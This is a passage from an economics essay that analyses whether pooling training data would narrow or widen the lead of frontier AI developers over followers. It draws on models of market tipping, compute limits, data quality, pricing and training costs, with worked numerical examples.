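The effect is weaker when customers react very strongly to errors. With b equal to 5, the leader would still have 92% of the market after both firms got the data. If b is very large and the dataset is too small for the follower to overtake the leader, neither firm buys it. If customers always choose the best model, a follower may gain a lot of data from a pool but hardly any customers.

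A narrower gap is not always better for customers. When only one firm can have the new dataset, customers as a group do best if the leader gets it, because most of them already use its product and would see fewer errors. Competition still matters to them, though. Dong and colleagues find that a leader without a rival would have no reason to buy the data.

### Markets that tip to one firm

The data-acquisition game happens only once, but in many markets the leader's advantage can also reinforce itself, because more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Bhargava and colleagues report that Argenton and Prüfer found in 2012 that this loop can leave one search engine with nearly all the customers.

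Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller extended the argument in 2021 with a model in which two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and user data makes each improvement cheaper. The firm with more users can therefore match or beat any improvement its rival makes at lower cost. Under mild conditions, the market moves towards monopoly. After that, neither firm has much reason to innovate, because the follower expects the leader to match it and the leader faces little threat. A dominant firm may also be able to use its data to enter a connected market and push that one towards monopoly too.

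If the two firms share their user data, both face the same cost of improvement and the market need not tip. The leader keeps its data and loses only the exclusive use of it. The argument appeals to competition regulators because the remedy does not require breaking up the leader or limiting its size.

Dong and colleagues' formula can illustrate such a loop, although they leave repeated competition to future research. Suppose each firm's data in one round comes from its users in the previous round, b is 2 (an invented value), and the leader starts with 60% of users.

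| Round | Leader's share if nobody shares | Leader's share if each firm can use half of the other's data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 54% |
| 3 | 96% | 53% |

In this example, once each firm can use more than a third of the other's data, their shares move back towards 50% whatever the leader's head start. If they shared only 13% of their data, the amount that firms choose to sell in Jones and Tonetti's model, the leader's share would end up at about 98%.

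Tipping depends on b. If b were below 1, the leader's advantage would shrink from round to round even without sharing. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest in markets where small differences in quality lead many customers to switch.

### How well the assumptions fit AI training

These models share several assumptions that AI training only partly meets. One is that firms gather data from their customers. Language model developers collect much of their text from the web, and having more customers does not give them more web pages. The feedback loop behind market tipping can therefore work only through what developers learn from people using their models. The tipping argument thus supports a mandate to share usage records more than it supports a pool of public text.

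Jones and Tonetti also assume that nobody can sell data exclusively, which rules out contracts like News Corp's exclusive licence with OpenAI. Paying data owners is not enough to produce broad use if the richest developer can also pay them to refuse to sell to everyone else. A policy that relied on data markets to narrow the gap would probably need to forbid exclusive contracts.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, data costs nothing to collect because it appears whenever someone buys something. Much AI training data is expensive, especially when specialists have to label it. Their March 2020 slides list two possible harms of forced sharing: firms may have less reason to collect data, and data markets may unravel. Their calculations include neither harm, so the welfare figures cannot show whether a sharing mandate would do as well as consumer ownership. The slides also raise the idea of narrower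 mandates, such as one for safety data after an aircraft crash.

The models also assume that pooled data is as good as a firm's own. In the game by Dong and colleagues, the new dataset is statistically the same as the data both firms already have. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. If other firms' data were useless to a given firm, α in the formula for D would be 1, the term for other firms' data would disappear, and every firm would be in the same position as under a ban on data sales. The model would still work, but sharing would bring no benefit.

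Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts which suggests that data about other products is sometimes of little help. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon gathered more weeks of data on it, but they improved little when there were more products in the same category. The assumption that pooled data is as good as a firm's own is more plausible for web text and computer code. Factory records and the logs of one company's chatbot fall somewhere between these and Amazon's sales data.

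*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* points to a related difficulty. Data is most useful to another firm when both serve the same customers, because they are then solving almost the same prediction problem. But those firms also compete directly, so they have the most reason to withhold the data most worth sharing. A voluntary pool is therefore likely to attract less useful data.

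AI training most clearly violates the assumption that firms are alike. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every firm is the same size and all data expires at the end of each period, so no firm has a head start. Dong and colleagues let firms hold different amounts of data but assume they learn from it at the same rate. Frontier developers have more computing power and more specialist staff than followers, so they can often do more with the same dataset.

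The pool in the example narrows the data gap only if the follower can use more than an eighth as much of it as the leader can. The example assumed that both could use all 10 units. If the follower had the resources to train on only 1.25 of them, it would end with 2.25 units to the leader's 18, and the leader would still have 8 times as much data.

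## The case that a shared pool favours the leaders

Unequal resources are also the basis of an argument that sharing data widens the gap. It has three premises:

1. A pool reaches everyone, including the leaders.
2. Data is worth more to a developer that has more complementary inputs, which are things that make data more useful, such as computing power, skilled staff and customers.
3. Leaders have more of these inputs than followers do.

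If all three are true, a leader gains more from a pool than a follower does. But "more" could mean points of capability, the ratio between failure rates, or money, and one pool can move these in different directions.

### How well the premises hold

Most existing programmes do reach everyone, but a leader gains only from data it did not already have.

It is harder to tell whether data is worth more to a developer with more computing power. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) built an economic model of a company that trains large language models. They used the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 between model size and training data. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and a value below 1 means the two work best when they grow together. Larger models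 need more computing power, so the result supports the premise, but the evidence comes from a curve fitted to training runs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still consider whether computing power can replace data an open question. To settle it, economists would ideally know what data each developer used, how its models performed and what they earned, but that information is not public.

Computing power also helps a developer find good data. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes a market in which developers test a dataset's quality with small training experiments, while sellers have only a rough idea of it. If half of all datasets are good and sellers judge theirs correctly 80% of the time, a tenth of all sellers hold a good dataset that they believe is poor and price too low. A developer that can run the tests buys those first.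 In a free pool of mixed quality, the same ability would let a leader pick out the best data.

A leader's private data may be another complement to the pool. *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust* (2026) argues that data gains value when its holder can cross-reference it with other data. A pool could also improve the leader's product and so attract more users, whose records would stay private.

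There is better evidence that leaders hold more of the complementary inputs, at least for computing power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration with an index that equals 1 when one company has the whole market and falls towards 0 as more companies share it equally. Computing and hardware scored 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies, and data companies scored 0.026, equivalent to about 38. The true concentration is probably higher, because the index counts business relationships and a few companies earn much of the revenue.

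*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) attributes this to high fixed costs, which favour firms that can pay from their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, add that the ability to train frontier models is concentrated in a few countries as well as a few firms. They discuss DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model narrowed the gap with American leaders in early 2025, and conclude that such efficiency gains reduce the leaders' advantage of scale but do not remove it. But they count privileged access to data as part of that advantage. If they are right, opening the leaders' own datasets to followers would reduce the advantage, though a pool of new data might not.

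### Access and performance effects

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked who benefits when AI systems learn more from the same amount of data. They concluded that such progress only partly helps firms with little data catch up, because it has two effects at once. The access effect brings a given capability within reach of more developers, since each needs less data to achieve it. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher capability with the data it has.

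A shared pool has the same two effects. Tucker and colleagues write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. They assume that more data always helps but that, past some point, each extra unit helps less than the one before. One of their ways to represent better learning is

f(d + c)

where c is a fixed amount, as though everyone had received c extra units of data. A pool of c new units does exactly that. Once returns diminish, the extra data raises a follower's performance by more than a leader's, which is why the 10-unit pool in the earlier example narrowed the gap.

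They also consider f(a × d), where a is greater than 1, which makes every unit of data more valuable. Shared tools for cleaning or labelling data would work like this, because they improve whatever a developer already has. If such a tool doubled the value of all data, a leader with 8 units would have the equivalent of 16 and a follower with 1 unit the equivalent of 2, so the leader would still have 8 times as much.

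Even when followers catch up in performance, the leader may gain more value, because a better model is worth more to a firm with more customers. If a model makes each user spend 5% more time on a service, a firm with 100 million users gains as much extra use as a firm with 1 million would gain from a 500% increase. Tucker and colleagues point out that companies with large datasets often invested in machine learning because they already had the customers and products to profit from it, as in digital advertising.

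In other markets, the best developer wins all the customers, even if its lead is small. A pool that gives everyone the same extra data leaves the ranking unchanged, so the leader keeps the whole market. This argument shows only that the pool fails to help the follower, not that it helps the leader.

When a product needs a minimum amount of data, a shared pool can give the leader a monopoly even as it narrows the relative gap in data. Suppose a self-driving service needs 15 units of data to be safe enough to sell, and the leader has 8 units and the follower 1. Neither can launch. A pool of 10 units brings the leader to 18 and the follower to 11, so only the leader can launch, although its data advantage has fallen from 8 times to about 1.6 times. If the threshold were 10, both could launch. If it were 5, the leader would already have had a monopoly, and the pool would end it. A pool therefore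 favours leaders in this way only when it is too small to bring followers over the threshold.

Small improvements can also be worth a lot when a model is already very good. A model that gets each task right with probability p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first error. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises that number from 99 to 999. A follower that goes from 80% to 90% gains over ten times as many percentage points, but its average run of correct tasks grows only from 4 to 9.

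In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied the same two effects to computing power. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This let many more people build such a classifier, but the largest spenders could use the savings to train more capable models. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect each new capability to appear first at the developers that spend most, then at mid-sized companies and finally among individuals.

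In practice leaders have also increased their spending much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Leaders now keep more of their methods private as well. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. A follower with the same data as OpenAI would therefore still lack some of the knowledge needed to use that data well.

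### When computing power sets the limit

The argument that a pool widens the gap is clearest when followers are short of computing power. Hao and Merrill describe the quality of a model as

q = min(a × n^α, b × d^β)

where n is the size of the model, d is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. The smaller of the two terms sets the quality, so extra data does nothing for a developer whose model is too small to benefit from it. Economists call this a Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. It exaggerates a little, since an elasticity of 0.76 still allows some substitution.

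A simpler version says that a developer's usable data is either what it holds or what its computers can process, whichever is smaller. Take the same leader and follower as before, with a pool of 10 units that neither already had, and give them unequal computing power:

| | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data its computers can process | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Data held before the pool | 8 | 1 | 8 |
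| Usable data before | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Data held after the pool | 18 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Usable data after | 18 | 2 | 9 |

The leader uses all 10 new units and the follower only one. The difference in usable data grows from 7 units to 16, and the leader goes from having 8 times as much usable data as the follower to 9 times as much, even though the follower now holds far more data than before.

The rise in the ratio is small and easy to reverse. Hao and Merrill take α and β to be about 0.3, and at that value the leader's model goes from 1.87 to 1.93 times the quality of the follower's. If the follower could process 2.25 units instead of 2, the ratio of usable data would stay at 8, and if it could process all 11, the ratio would fall to 1.6. The ratio would also fall, to 6.5, if the leader had already collected 5 of the 10 units, because it would then end with 13.

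The follower would need much more computing power to use the whole pool. In Hao and Merrill's model, the best model size grows in proportion to the data, so the computing power needed for training grows with the square of the data. Going from 2 usable units to 11 would take about 30 times as much computing power, while keeping the ratio at 8 would take only about 27% more. A government that wants a pool to help followers could therefore prevent this kind of widening with a fairly modest grant of computing time, but letting them use everything would cost far more.

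The follower may also have a reason to buy that computing power itself. Hao and Merrill show that when a shortage of data limits a company, the most profitable amount to spend on training grows roughly with the square of the data available, so a pool could make investors more willing to fund a follower. The company in their analysis has no competitors, however, and a follower that expects to lose its customers to the leader may not find the same investment worthwhile.

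### Why good data is worth most at the frontier

The compute-limited case treats all data as equally good. He and colleagues consider quality instead. They measure a model's capability z as the share of tasks it can solve, from 0 to 1, and assume that

z = 1 − (C + 1)^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training and b is the quality of the data. Rearranged, the formula gives the computing power needed to reach capability z:

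C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

Better data lowers this cost, and the saving rises steeply as z approaches 1. The table compares ordinary data (b = 1) with better data (b = 2).

| Target capability | Cost with b = 1 | Cost with b = 2 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 30.6 | 968 |

A developer aiming for 0.50 would pay very little for the better data, but one aiming for 0.999 would pay up to 968 units. He and colleagues conclude that good data is an ordinary commodity for developers with modest targets and a bottleneck at the frontier. They use this to explain why developers have moved from collecting web pages indiscriminately to buying material from experts. It also explains why leaders can afford to test datasets before they buy, since the cost of testing is roughly fixed while the saving from a good dataset grows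 with the target.

Suppose the follower has a computing budget of 1, the leader has 9, and a pool gives both of them the better data.

| Who has the better data | Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Absolute gap | Follower's failures ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Only the leader | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 50 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 25 |

If neither had the better data before, the pool narrows the absolute gap in failure rates from 0.40 to 0.24, but the follower goes from failing 5 times as often as the leader to failing 25 times as often. The ratio rises because it equals 5^b, where 5 is the leader's value of C + 1 divided by the follower's, and better data raises b. Improving the data for both developers therefore magnifies the effect of any advantage the leader has in computing power.

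If the leader already had the better data, the same pool narrows the gap on both measures. The absolute gap falls from 0.49 to 0.24 and the ratio from 50 to 25. The leader is more likely to start with the better data according to He and colleagues' own account of the data market, in which a frontier developer will pay far more for good data than anyone else. A pool containing only data that leaders have already bought can't widen the gap, but it may be hard to fill because the data's owners can sell it at a high price.

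When the data is initially poor, a pool can widen even the absolute gap. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.5 for both developers takes the follower from 0.16 to 0.29 and the leader from 0.44 to 0.68, so the gap grows from 0.28 to 0.39. With these budgets, the absolute gap is largest when b is about 0.75 and shrinks as b rises further.

All of this depends on treating data quality as an exponent. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, whom He and colleagues cite, put quality into the scaling law in a different way:

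L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Here Q is the share of the training data that is clean, and the rest of the formula follows the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on up to 10 billion tokens, scrambling from none to half of the text samples. The fitted values of β and γ were almost equal, both about 0.40, so a dataset with half its samples scrambled was about as useful as a clean dataset half the size.

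On this evidence, better data works like more data, as in Tucker and colleagues' f(a × d). Cleaning up a half-scrambled dataset would cut the data term of the loss by about 24% for both the leader and the follower, so the ratio between their data terms wouldn't change. The follower would still have a larger loss because its model is smaller, but the formula wouldn't turn a fivefold difference into a 25-fold one. The comparison isn't exact, because Subramanyam and colleagues measure loss and He and colleagues measure the share of tasks solved.

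Some evidence suggests that data can change an exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistical properties of text to predict how fast a model's loss falls as the amount of training text grows. The properties are how much a longer context helps to predict the next token and how quickly the link between tokens weakens with distance. The trained models matched the prediction, so texts with different statistics should have different exponents. But that exponent applies to the amount of text, whereas b in He and colleagues' formula applies to computing power. A pool of cleaner text also might not change the exponent.

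A pool of very good data may also be too small to help a leader much. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studies images and captions from the web, finds that the best of this data is scarce and quickly loses value when a model trains on it repeatedly. If the same is true of text, a follower with a small computing budget could train on the whole pool once, while a leader with a large budget would have to repeat it many times or mix in worse data.

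### How a small lead can take the whole market

A leader that keeps only a small advantage may still keep all its customers. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, some firms lose market share after sharing data, while He and colleagues describe a market in which the follower sells nothing.

Their customers are workers with different levels of skill. A worker with skill 0.30 can solve 30% of tasks alone and 90% with a model of capability 0.90. A model therefore sets a minimum for the share of tasks its users can solve. A worker with skill 0.95 gains nothing from that model and doesn't buy it.

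Suppose the leader's model has a capability of 0.90 and the follower's 0.50. Every worker below 0.50 would reach 0.90 with the leader's model and 0.50 with the follower's, so they all weigh the same extra 0.40 against the same difference in price and choose the same firm. The follower has no group of customers to itself, because workers between 0.50 and 0.90 have no use for its model. Even if the follower cuts its price to what it costs to run the model, the leader can charge just under 0.40 more and still win every customer the two compete for.

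The following results assume that running a model costs nothing and that workers' skills are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They use the capabilities from the previous example.

| Who has the better data | Leader's price (just under) | Workers who buy the leader's model | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only the leader | 0.49 | 50% | 0.245 | 0 |
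| Both | 0.24 | 75% | 0.18 | 0 |

The pool doesn't change the follower's sales, but it reduces the leader's revenue. The leader's price can't exceed its absolute lead in capability, which shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24 when both get the better data. The lower price attracts more workers, but not enough to make up for the loss. So in this model, customers benefit most from a pool, and the leader would prefer exclusive access to the data.

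Customers may lose that benefit later, because a follower with no sales can't pay for its next training run. If the follower gave up, the leader with a capability of 0.99 could raise its price from 0.24 to about 0.50, the monopoly price.

A pool that brought two developers level wouldn't end the competition between them either. With equal models, they would push prices down to the cost of running the models, and neither would recover what it spent on training. A developer that got slightly ahead could win every customer at a small profit on each. He and colleagues show that getting ahead is worthwhile as long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra training cost. They assume both developers have the same costs, so either could pull ahead. A developer with much more computing power would be more likely to do so.

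The result does not depend on the model acting as a floor. It also holds under more general assumptions about how AI raises workers' output, including when better models help skilled workers more. In that case, though, the leader may have to sell a cheap basic model alongside its best one to keep rivals out.

The size of the leader's advantage depends on what buyers pay for. Workers in He and colleagues' paper value a model by the share of tasks it solves, and by that measure the pool reduces the lead. But the pool increases the lead for a buyer who wants a model to work for a long time without errors. By Tucker and colleagues' formula, the leader goes from 9 tasks before an error to 99 and the follower from 1 to 3, so the lead grows from 8 tasks to 96. Such buyers would pay the leader a higher premium after the pool than before it.

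Hao and Merrill offer indirect evidence on how much buyers value quality. They use Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power used in training grows about fivefold a year. In their model, that pace is too fast to be profitable if each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price buyers will pay, and makes sense only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality. Applied to two competing firms, their formula implies that if a shared pool doubled the quality of both models, the leader's price premium would grow by about 70%. But the spending may be a mistake, and Hao and Merrill think returns to quality probably diminish faster.

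### Performance ceilings and good-enough models

A leader cannot keep its advantage on a task that has almost no room for improvement. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds very little. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, which a model reaches when further accuracy no longer matters to its users. A voice-controlled device that understands a fixed list of commands doesn't need to recognise rare words. Once the leader is near a ceiling, shared data or cheaper computing power hardly improves its model, and the followers catch up.

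The formula from He and colleagues also has a ceiling, because no model can solve more than 100% of tasks. If the pool raised b to 4, the follower would reach 0.94 and the leader 0.9999. The leader could then charge only about 0.06, even though the follower would fail 625 times as often as the leader.

Ceilings don't always remove a leader's advantage. Some uses of AI set competitors directly against each other, and a trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues give lawsuits and entertainment as other examples. Leaders can also keep customers for reasons other than quality. In 2023 Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which made it less convenient to switch to an equally good rival.

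Followers may not need to match the leader if many customers want only a good-enough model. In Hao and Merrill's account, each buyer has a minimum quality and will not pay for a model below it. If those minimums are spread evenly across the capability scale, then before the pool a follower at 0.50 can satisfy 56% of the buyers that a leader at 0.90 can. Once both have the better data, their capabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.99, and the share rises to 76%. If those buyers care only whether a model meets their minimum, the follower can compete for them on price.

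Followers can also specialise. Pilz and colleagues mention models from 2023 that were well behind GPT-4 on general tests but better than it in finance, coding assistance or role-playing. Marty and Warin report a similar argument by Abbott and Marar, who think a small model trained on the right data can beat a larger, less focused one. A pool of data from one industry could help a follower specialise, although a leader with access to the same pool could adapt its own model too.

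He and colleagues assume every model costs the same to run, but if the follower's were cheaper, it would take the whole market whenever its cost advantage exceeded the leader's advantage in capability. In the example, the follower's model would have to be cheaper by more than 0.40 per worker with ordinary data, but only 0.24 with the better data. This may partly explain why open-weight models, which are usually much cheaper to run, have gained so much ground on OpenRouter while still trailing the frontier.

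## The case that data is not what holds others back

Followers may lack computing power, skilled staff or the money to pay for both, and this shortage, rather than a lack of data, may limit what they can achieve now. On this view, sharing data would hardly change the gap, because followers can already get most of the data they need and more would help them little.

### Data that followers can already get

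Abbott and Marar set out this view at length in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 law journal article. They work at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in the US. They oppose data-sharing mandates and favour "permissionless innovation", the principle that regulators should let new technologies develop and should deal with harms as they appear.

Much of the case rests on free data collections. Common Crawl holds data from 50 billion web pages, The Pile combines 22 datasets into 825 gigabytes, and LAION pairs 5.85 billion images with text. A start-up can also license data, buy it from brokers, or adapt someone else's open-weight model, which takes far less data than training one from scratch.

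Abbott and Marar also point out that Google had much more user data than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared, yet fell behind OpenAI in the chatbot market. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of that market and Google's Gemini had 14.6%. So having more user data does not guarantee a lead. But Google's data was mainly things like search records, which differ from the conversations a chatbot learns from. OpenAI probably now has more of those conversations than any rival.

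Their conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because they count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays newcomers in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. By that definition, a follower could be short of data for years without facing a barrier to entry. Their argument is about whether regulators should act, and someone could agree with it and still think that data affects the gap.

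*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reaches a similar view of data from a different political starting point. Küsters and Kullas write for cep, a European think tank that worries about Europe's dependence on foreign technology and wants competition authorities to move faster. They rate the competition problem as high in computing power and moderate in training data. Nvidia sells between 80% and 92% of AI chips, depending on how one defines the market, and three American companies control 63% of cloud computing. Large data centres also need grid connections that only the richest companies can reliably secure. Agreement between supporters and opponents of intervention gives this view of data some added weight.

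Computing power can also substitute for data, though not the reverse. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that developers can in effect replace training data with computing power by generating synthetic examples or letting a model practise against itself. Küsters and Kullas give the example of DeepSeek, which used about 600,000 synthetic reasoning samples to fine-tune its R1 model. Abbott and Marar concede that a model that relies too heavily on synthetic data can become less accurate over time.

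### Diminishing returns

Abbott and Marar argue that extra data eventually stops being worth having. A facial recognition system trained on a million representative faces may gain little from more, and a rival with a better algorithm could still take its developer's customers. Cleaning and sorting data also costs more as the collection grows.

Scaling laws support the claim that returns to data diminish. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of a model's loss that depends on data is B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data. The table sets B to 1 and β to 0.4, which is close to the value Subramanyam and colleagues found. In every row, the leader has twice as much data as the follower.

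| Follower's data | Leader's data | Follower's data term | Leader's data term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A twofold lead in data matters less as both developers collect more. By the last row, any large gap between their models must come from something else, such as model size.

Diminishing returns support this argument only if followers already have plenty of data. A follower that starts with little would benefit more from pooled data, so whether data holds followers back depends on how much of each kind they have. They probably have enough web text that more would add little, but they may have few recordings of expert work.

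Another of Abbott and Marar's examples works against them. They say that a system trained on 100,000 varied faces will recognise people in a large American city better than one trained on a million faces of a single gender or race. They fairly conclude that the size of a collection is not decisive. But a follower that cannot get varied faces cannot make up for it with a larger number of similar ones. More of the same data brings diminishing returns, and a new kind of data may raise those returns again.

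### What it costs to make and run a model

Korinek and Vipra, who are less sure than Abbott and Marar that competition will last, explain the leaders' advantage through costs. They divide the cost of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses, into three parts:

- **Pre-training** teaches the model from a huge body of data. The developer pays for this once, however many people use the result. By one estimate, the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023.
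- **Fine-tuning** adapts the model to a particular use. It is also a fixed cost, but a much smaller one.
- **Running the model** costs a little for every request. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens from GPT-4o, which was probably close to its own cost.

High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale, because the cost of training is spread over more customers as a developer grows. The same model can also correct prose, check code and plan holidays, which creates economies of scope.

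A hypothetical example shows how much free data would change. Suppose training costs $1 billion, including $100 million for data, and serving each user costs $20 a year. The leader has 100 million users and the follower has 5 million.

| Yearly cost per user | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its data | $30 | $220 | $190 |
| A pool supplies the data free | $29 | $200 | $171 |

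The data pool saves the follower $20 per user and the leader only $1, but the follower still spends far more per user. Free data has removed a tenth of the cost difference because data made up a tenth of the training bill.

Rising training costs also limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers together pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $2 billion a year on training. At most ten developers can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. If training costs tripled each year for two years while the $20 billion doubled each year, each developer would need $18 billion, and the $80 billion available would support only four. Korinek and Vipra see a growing push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than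 several. They don't know whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

Competition was fierce in late 2024. Users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Developers behind the frontier had even less pricing power. Meta came late to language models and could not match the leaders, so it gave its Llama models away. Korinek and Vipra describe this as competition pushing the price to zero. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising, but a start-up with no other business would soon run out of cash, whatever data it had.

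Skilled staff tend to go where the computing power is, because researchers want to work on the most advanced models. Newcomers therefore often have to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with the company, which gives some idea of what an experienced team is worth.

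### What frontier developers spend

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Anthropic has promised to spend up to $567 billion on compute, more than four times the $131 billion it has on hand. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes the first figure from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing and put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two totals probably cover different things.

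*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion, relying on accounts the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. The rest covered salaries, data and everything else.

Estimates of spending on data are rougher. The feature article *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and industry insiders expected AI developers to spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it by about five companies. That is about $2 billion each, compared with the nearly $17 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft. If OpenAI's spending on data was typical, it was about a tenth of the company's combined spending on data and payments to Microsoft.

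Part of the data budget goes on reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks or workplaces where a model practises and is scored automatically. Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on them over the year from September 2025, according to a press report that Barber and Denain recount in Epoch AI's newsletter. That would be about 6% of a year's spending on computing and infrastructure at the company's rate for the first half of 2026. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a far lower estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures are uncertain, and Wing's comes from an investment firm and covers only the makers of coding and computer-use environments.

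Still, an input can be important even if developers spend little on it. They paid nothing for most of their web text, and they could not have built their models without it. But the figures do show that free data would save a leader little money, and that a follower with free data would still face most of a frontier developer's costs.

Followers may be able to rent the computing power they need. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the leading developers used only a minority of the world's AI computing power, although their share was rising. So for many followers, the underlying shortage is money. Korinek and Vipra treat xAI as evidence for this, since Elon Musk's company produced one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. But xAI also trains on posts from X, the social network Musk owns, so its rise cannot show that money alone was enough.

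### How long a lead lasts

If private data gave leading developers a durable advantage, their leads should last, but so far they have been short. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 without access to OpenAI's user data.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks what it calls the economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers on it has grown from two to eight in three years, and each usually stays on it for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

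A cheap model of modest ability can be on the economic frontier, so these figures do not mean that eight developers match the best model. The OECD also finds that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China and that investment is becoming more concentrated. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

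Open-weight models have followed close behind closed ones. Küsters and Kullas report that the performance gap between them shrank from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks in one year. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models closing in on American frontier models that were only months old. Epoch AI's later averages fit that description, with open-weight models lagging by four months and Chinese models by seven.

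Leadership among open models has changed hands too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. However, downloads measure popularity, and many people download small models that are far from the frontier.

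These short leads are evidence against data as a lasting advantage, but they are equally evidence against the claim that computing power separates the leaders from the rest, because the leaders spend far more on chips than most of the developers who catch up with them. One explanation is that followers avoid much of the leaders' trial and error, or learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). A company that can learn from others should need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of its research computing into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compared them with OpenAI. MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

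Future leads could also last longer. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster than anyone else. A data pool would not stop that. Küsters and Kullas think competition between models has improved a great deal since 2024, but warn that the cost of the next generation could concentrate the market again.

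### Which kinds of data the view fits

The main objection to this argument is that followers can get public text, but expert-made data, users' conversations and companies' internal records are harder to get.

A lack of public text does not hold others back. A start-up can download Common Crawl as easily as OpenAI can, so pooling the same pages would not change the gap. But access to new pages is getting worse. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 count in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Such blocks affect leaders too, although a leader may have kept copies of pages that a newcomer can no longer collect.

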